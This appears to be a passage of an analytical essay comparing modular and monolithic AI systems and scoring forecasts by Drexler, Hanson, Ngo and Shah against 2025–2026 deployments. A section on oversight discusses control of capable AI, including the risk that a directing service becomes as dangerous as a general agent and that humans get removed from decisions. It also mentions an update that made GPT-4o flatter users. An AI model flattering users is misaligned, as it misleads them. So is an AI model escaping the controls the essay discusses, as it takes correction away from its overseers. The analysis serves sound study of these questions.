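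Businesses may have more success with routing because many of their requests are repetitive. A company that sorts a million invoices can test three models on a sample and send the rest to the cheapest one that works, while OpenAI's router had to choose a model for each new question from an unknown user. Many answers changed between two versions of the same model, so Mills goes too far in concluding that routing turns models into interchangeable commodities. A business that switches between suppliers has to test its prompts on every model it might use.

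Safety is the other reason routing is still used. Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, divert suspicious requests to a weaker model. This is easier in one respect than choosing the best model for each request, because the router only has to detect a few kinds of danger. A false alarm gives the user a worse answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards without retraining its main model.

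### Alibaba separates two ways of answering

Alibaba moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. The main Qwen3 models it released in April 2025 could each reason at length or answer directly, depending on a setting. In July the Qwen team announced that it would instead train separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models to get the best quality from each.

This is weak evidence that two styles of answering can interfere with each other when they share weights. The new models had also received other improvements, and the announcement included no comparison that isolated the effect of the split. A month later, DeepSeek did the reverse with V3.1, which combined the direct answers and long reasoning it had previously offered in separate models, V3 and R1.

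A developer with two models can change the style of direct answers without risking the reasoning model, but has to repeat any improvement that both need, such as more recent knowledge. A customer who runs the models on their own computers has to store and operate both. OpenAI's later decision to use one model suggests that developers can learn to control the interference, if it exists.

### Depending on one model

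A business that uses a single general model for everything can lose every function at once. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface were largely unavailable for more than four hours. A new monitoring service had overloaded the software managing OpenAI's servers, which stopped products that had no direct connection with the service.

A second supplier improves availability if its model can take over when the first fails. A model that is available 99.5 per cent of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such models fail independently and either can do the work, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But if a system needs ten such specialised parts for every request, and they fail independently, it will be available 0.995¹⁰ of the time, or 95.1 per cent, and down for about 430 hours a year. Modular design therefore improves availability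 when parts can replace one another and reduces it when every part is essential.

Failures in different systems may also be linked. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages within hours. Some observers suspected that users switching from ChatGPT had overloaded its rivals, though nobody confirmed this.

Users can also lose access to a model more gradually, when its provider retires it. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after their launch, and moved existing conversations to newer models. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May, paying users could keep the old model for three months. OpenAI also plans to retire custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, and has advised people to test the replacements. A company that runs an open model on its own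 machines can avoid such deadlines if it is willing to maintain the machines and go without improvements.

Using several models gives less protection against wrong answers than against outages. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models tended to make similar errors even when they came from different companies. Distillation could add to this problem, since a student model can inherit its teacher's faults.

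In a modular system, a second model may therefore be a poor check on the first. A tool that works differently, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, is less likely to share a language model's mistakes.

### Missing records of cost

Public records of deployed systems have improved since Willison (2023) complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed "in completely undocumented and mysterious ways". OpenAI's release notes now record at least five changes to ChatGPT's everyday model between March and October 2026. These changes support premise 1, that useful systems must change continually, although some reflect competition more than necessity.

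The notes describe what users received, but seldom what went wrong or how much work a change took. Companies tend to publish detailed accounts of failures that customers have already noticed, as with GPT-4o and Claude Code. A regression that few people noticed, or that a company caught before release, usually goes unreported. Businesses that build systems from many small models have even less reason to publish their failures, so a count of known incidents would make general models look worse than they are.

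No company has published maintenance costs for a monolithic and a modular AI system that do the same work. A useful comparison would make the same series of requested changes to two such systems and record the labour hours, computing costs and number of regressions for each change. It would also have to include the cost of testing, both to the developer and to the thousands of customers who check their own prompts after every update. Without those figures, these records can show how each kind of system fails, but not which is cheaper to maintain.

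## Forecasts of modular AI compared with what was built

Companies had many reasons for building their AI products as they did, so the products' histories are weak evidence of whether the argument for modular AI is sound. Another way to test the argument is to compare forecasts made before 2024 with the systems of 2025 and 2026. Several people used evidence from software, business or machine learning to predict whether modular or monolithic AI would prevail.

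### Drexler's services

The most detailed forecast is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which the engineer Eric Drexler wrote between 2016 and 2018. He was replying to researchers who pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself, and he proposed thinking about services instead. A service is a task, such as translating a document or recognising the objects in front of a car, that a system performs for a person or another program.

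Drexler expected developers to keep adding services until together they covered nearly every task, including the development of new services. If a factory wanted to automate a new kind of inspection, for example, one service would collect its requirements, others would design, train and test a suitable model, and another would monitor the model in use. The collection could then do anything a general agent could, even if no single part was general. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services.

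Drexler based much of his case on how programmers work. They use separation of concerns, giving each part of a program one matter to deal with, and encapsulation, hiding a part's workings behind an interface, as Parnas recommended. Drexler wrote that dividing large functions into smaller ones had been essential to making software "comprehensible, implementable, and maintainable". He expected the same principles to apply to AI at any level of ability.

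Drexler also argued that bodies of knowledge such as organic chemistry and financial management depend little on each other, so machines could learn them separately, as people do. He doubted that training one system for both witty conversation and skilful driving would bring much benefit. But one of his examples supports broad training equally well. A model trained only on roads will rarely see a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. He concluded that a driving system should draw on a separate component with wide knowledge of human behaviour. A developer could instead train one model on both roads and playgrounds, which is closer to what developers of language models did.

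To match tasks with services, Drexler suggested describing each as a list of numbers and choosing the service whose list points in the most similar direction:

similarity = (**t** · **s**) / (|**t**| × |**s**|)

If a task is represented by the vector (0.6, 0.8), a translation service by (1, 0) and a coding service by (0, 1), the task's similarities to the two services are 0.6 and 0.8, so the system chooses the coding service. FlexOlmo's router makes a similar comparison, but it chooses among experts inside a single model.

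### Description and recommendation

Drexler wrote that his model both described how AI was developing and recommended how people should develop it. This makes the forecast hard to score, because a company that builds one general agent may have disproved the description or merely ignored the advice. He also defined services broadly enough to include agents, and even the building of the general agents he considered unnecessary. On that definition, a single model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions is still providing services.

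Some of his claims were specific enough to test. He wrote that services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design "will or readily could be" separate systems. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system to very different subjects. He saw no compelling practical reason to build general agents, though he thought people would probably build them anyway. He also expected developers to keep the training of systems separate from their use. Developers would collect experience from many copies of a system, train a better version centrally, and test it before release.

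### Hanson on the size of services

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson asked how much each AI service would do. He called a service "lumpy" if it covers a wide range of tasks and would be much less efficient if divided. He compared services with firms. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract for the work would be hard to write. Otherwise it is usually better off buying from someone else. These considerations limit the size of firms, and Hanson thought that people who expected one giant AI system were ignoring similar limits. He also accused them of underestimating, as beginners typically do, how hard it is to build large programs without internal structure.

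Hanson's comparison works fairly well for tools. A database lookup or a proof check is easy to specify, and general models now leave both to outside programs. Two halves of a new program need close coordination, and developers have had trouble dividing that work among agents. The comparison works less well for the breadth of the model itself. Translation and programming need little coordination, and a customer could easily buy them separately, but one set of weights now does both. A firm's accountant and chemist each had to learn to read, whereas a developer can teach a model to read once and use that ability for both jobs.

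Hanson also quoted Peter McCluskey, another reader of Drexler's report, who thought modularity mattered less for machine learning than for ordinary software. This seems right about building a model, because the training algorithm fits the internal parts together without anyone having to understand them. But modularity could still matter just as much for maintaining a model.

### Ngo's objection: tasks that don't divide

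In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he doubted that services would remain competitive after that, and argued that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while constantly revising it. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay.

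Ngo objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others, but not to modules themselves. Systems that learned their own internal representations were already outperforming systems that people had designed. He also expected many services to need the same cognitive abilities, which would make it more efficient to combine the services.

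He was largely right about this. One general language model can now read a long report and write an essay about it with the same weights. But human-readable interfaces between components have done better than he expected. Agents pass one another notes in ordinary language, and models send tools structured requests that an engineer can inspect. These interfaces lose information, as Cognition complained, but they let a developer connect parts that nobody trained together.

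### Shah and Dai: integration and assembly

Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, predicted that structured systems would come first because they need less computing power, and that more integrated ones would gradually replace them at each task. He thought deep learning had shown that training a system on a whole task works better than dividing the task by hand. Several later changes fit his prediction well. DeepSeek's main model took over the work of a small helper model, and OpenAI replaced much of ChatGPT's automatic routing with a setting on one model.

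One reader of Shah's summary suggested a compromise in which a single language service could support text classification, keyboard correction and translation, and learn from the errors in all three. Shah replied that people would find the shared service's internal representations harder to interpret as the services using it became more specialised. This design would be modular as a product but monolithic in training, which is roughly how many businesses now use a general model.

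Another reader, Wei Dai, asked what would stop someone from assembling the services into a general agent, for example by connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans and giving both access to the internet and any other services they needed. Shah answered that Drexler probably wouldn't count this as the kind of agent he had in mind, because nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal.

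Dai was right that people would build general agents promptly. In March 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop of planning and acting with access to the internet, but it often got stuck. Agents became much more useful after developers trained general models to plan, call tools and recover from mistakes. The successful agents depended more on a better general model than on a collection of specialised services.

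### A manager model and its specialists

A simpler forecast from 2023 was that the first system to resemble general intelligence might be organised like a company, with a manager model that gives each task to a specialist. The manager wouldn't have to be the most capable part. The main argument was that even if a general model could eventually learn every specialist's job, using the specialists might still be more efficient, much as people use calculators instead of learning to do huge sums in their heads.

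In 2023 ChatGPT often made illegal chess moves. The chess program Stockfish can't, because its programmers built in the rules. Letting Stockfish choose the moves would have turned ChatGPT from a player worse than a beginner into one better than any human. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions, ran a chess tournament for general models, which weren't allowed to use chess engines. OpenAI's o3 won, but another model, Kimi K2, lost its match to o3 because it repeatedly failed to produce a legal move. A general model still plays best by running Stockfish. However, a coding agent can download Stockfish when somebody asks for it, so a developer needn't permanently build specialised programs around the model.

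ChatGPT made mistakes when adding large numbers, and a plugin that connected it to the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha corrected many of them. OpenAI dropped its plugins in 2024, but models can still pass calculations to other software, and they now do so more flexibly by writing and running a short program. The forecast that AI would rely on specialised parts did less well for mathematics as a whole, because general models went on to solve olympiad problems without a specialised prover.

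The third example was an automatic maker of video essays. In 2023, a single network trained on YouTube videos would probably have produced nonsense. Its developer would have needed one measure of error that covered the words, speech and pictures, and there was less data for the combination than for each part. A chain of specialist models looked much more practical. ChatGPT would write the script, a voice model would read it, and Midjourney would draw the pictures, perhaps from prompts written by another model.

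By 2025 this example had partly reversed. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could generate short clips in which the speech and sound matched the picture. A chain was still useful for longer explanatory videos. Google's NotebookLM, for example, turned a user's documents into narrated slides, with illustrations from a separate image model. The difference probably comes from how closely the parts have to match. Lips and speech must agree at every moment, whereas narration and illustrations can mostly be made separately from a finished script.

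The idea of a manager also fits teams with a lead agent, though the agents in a team are often copies of one model and so less specialised than a company's staff.

### Whether divided systems are easier to oversee

Drexler cared about modularity largely because he thought it would make very capable AI easier to control. Developers could test components separately, limit the information each one received, and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. He said this would reduce, but not solve, the problems of controlling general agents.

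Ngo replied that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He was especially worried about the service that directed the others. It would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans, so it might be as dangerous as the agent it replaced. He also expected companies to remove people from decisions once human involvement only slowed things down. As an example of such a delay, McCluskey suggested that cancer cures might arrive hours or months later if people had to approve each subtask in the search for them.

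Drexler's plan for independent critics has a further weakness. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay on his Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) proposal, argues that most important AI systems will probably descend from a few base models, so faults in a base model could spread to every system built on it. The essay adds that this might be roughly offset because a few developers are easier to regulate than many. The finding that different models often make the same mistakes somewhat supports the worry about shared faults.

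### What Drexler's forecast missed

The main complaint in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is that Drexler left out foundation models, which developers train broadly once and then adapt to many tasks. The essay describes the impression his report gave, while allowing that he may not have intended it, as one in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task. It uses invented figures to show why this would be wasteful. Suppose automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. For *n* tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are

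separate models: 1,000*n*

one general model, adapted: 999 + *n*

A specialised model and a general model cost the same for one task. For ten tasks, separate specialised models cost $10 trillion in total, while one general model costs about $1 trillion. The essay concludes that progress could come in one large "lump", contrary to what Hanson expected, and that only a few firms could afford the best general models. It still predicts that companies will make smaller specialised versions, because these cost less to run.

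The calculation assumes that tasks share most of their learning. If adapting the general model cost $900 billion per task, the saving would disappear. Drexler's comparison of chemistry with finance assumes instead that separate fields share little. For language models, the shared part turned out to be large, since both subjects require reading, writing and reasoning. The calculation also covers only the cost of building the models, not of checking every task whenever the shared model changes.

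Drexler (2023), in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, conceded that language models had shown that one technology could provide many specialised services, whereas he had imagined a specialised system for each. He accepted that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex to build, and that such agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought. He still considered his overall model a good fit, because developers were adapting general models to particular tasks through fine-tuning and prompts.

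In the same reassessment, Drexler made a new prediction that is easier to check. He thought the best general-purpose language systems would very likely use several models, even for tasks that mainly involved language. GPT-5's router seemed to confirm this until OpenAI retreated from it. Routing survives elsewhere, so the prediction was partly right.

Drexler was more confident in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective from around the end of 2025. He wrote that systems with many components had become dominant and that coordinating them had become central. To support the first claim, he cited the February 2024 article by Zaharia and colleagues, which was itself partly a forecast and whose examples have aged unevenly. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* also criticises him for saying too little about when people might still want agents and how concentrated the AI economy will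 become. These are two of the main points on which his critics disagreed with him.

### One model or millions of copies

People still disagree about whether Drexler's forecast failed. The argument that it did starts from the small number of leading general models. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same trained knowledge and mostly the same habits, and a developer can replace them all with one update. This looks very different from the economy of separately built services that Drexler forecast.

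The argument that the forecast held up is based on how people use these models. Each copy typically works on a limited task for a particular user, with its own instructions, tools and permissions, and the copies don't pursue a common plan. Even *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes current AI as a pool of resources that people arrange into thousands of different roles.

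These accounts differ more in what they count than in the facts they report. A million conversations with one model can be counted as a million deployments or as one set of weights. For maintenance, it is more useful to look at how far a change spreads. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users affected separate conversations on every subject, whereas a company that replaces the search tool in its own product leaves other companies' products unchanged.

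The forecasts therefore score differently at each level:

| Forecast | Weights | Training | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: many task-focused services | Mostly wrong for language, coding and mathematics; right for chess and predicting protein structures | Right that training would stay separate from use; wrong about the value of broad training | Largely right about tools and limited roles |
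| A manager directing specialists | Right for chess; wrong for short video clips | Right where developers build the specialists separately | Right about tools; less so about agents, which are often copies of one model |
| Ngo and Shah: integrated systems overtake divided ones | Largely right | Mostly right, although some developers now train specialists and then distil them into one model | Partly right: general models absorbed some routers and helpers, but still rely on outside tools |

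Drexler was most accurate about products. His analogy with software fit them best because their tools and databases are ordinary software. He was least accurate about weights, where one broadly trained model could spread the cost of training across many tasks. Maintenance doesn't explain either result very well. Developers added search tools mainly because weights can't contain today's news, and they built general models mainly because those performed better or cost less per task.
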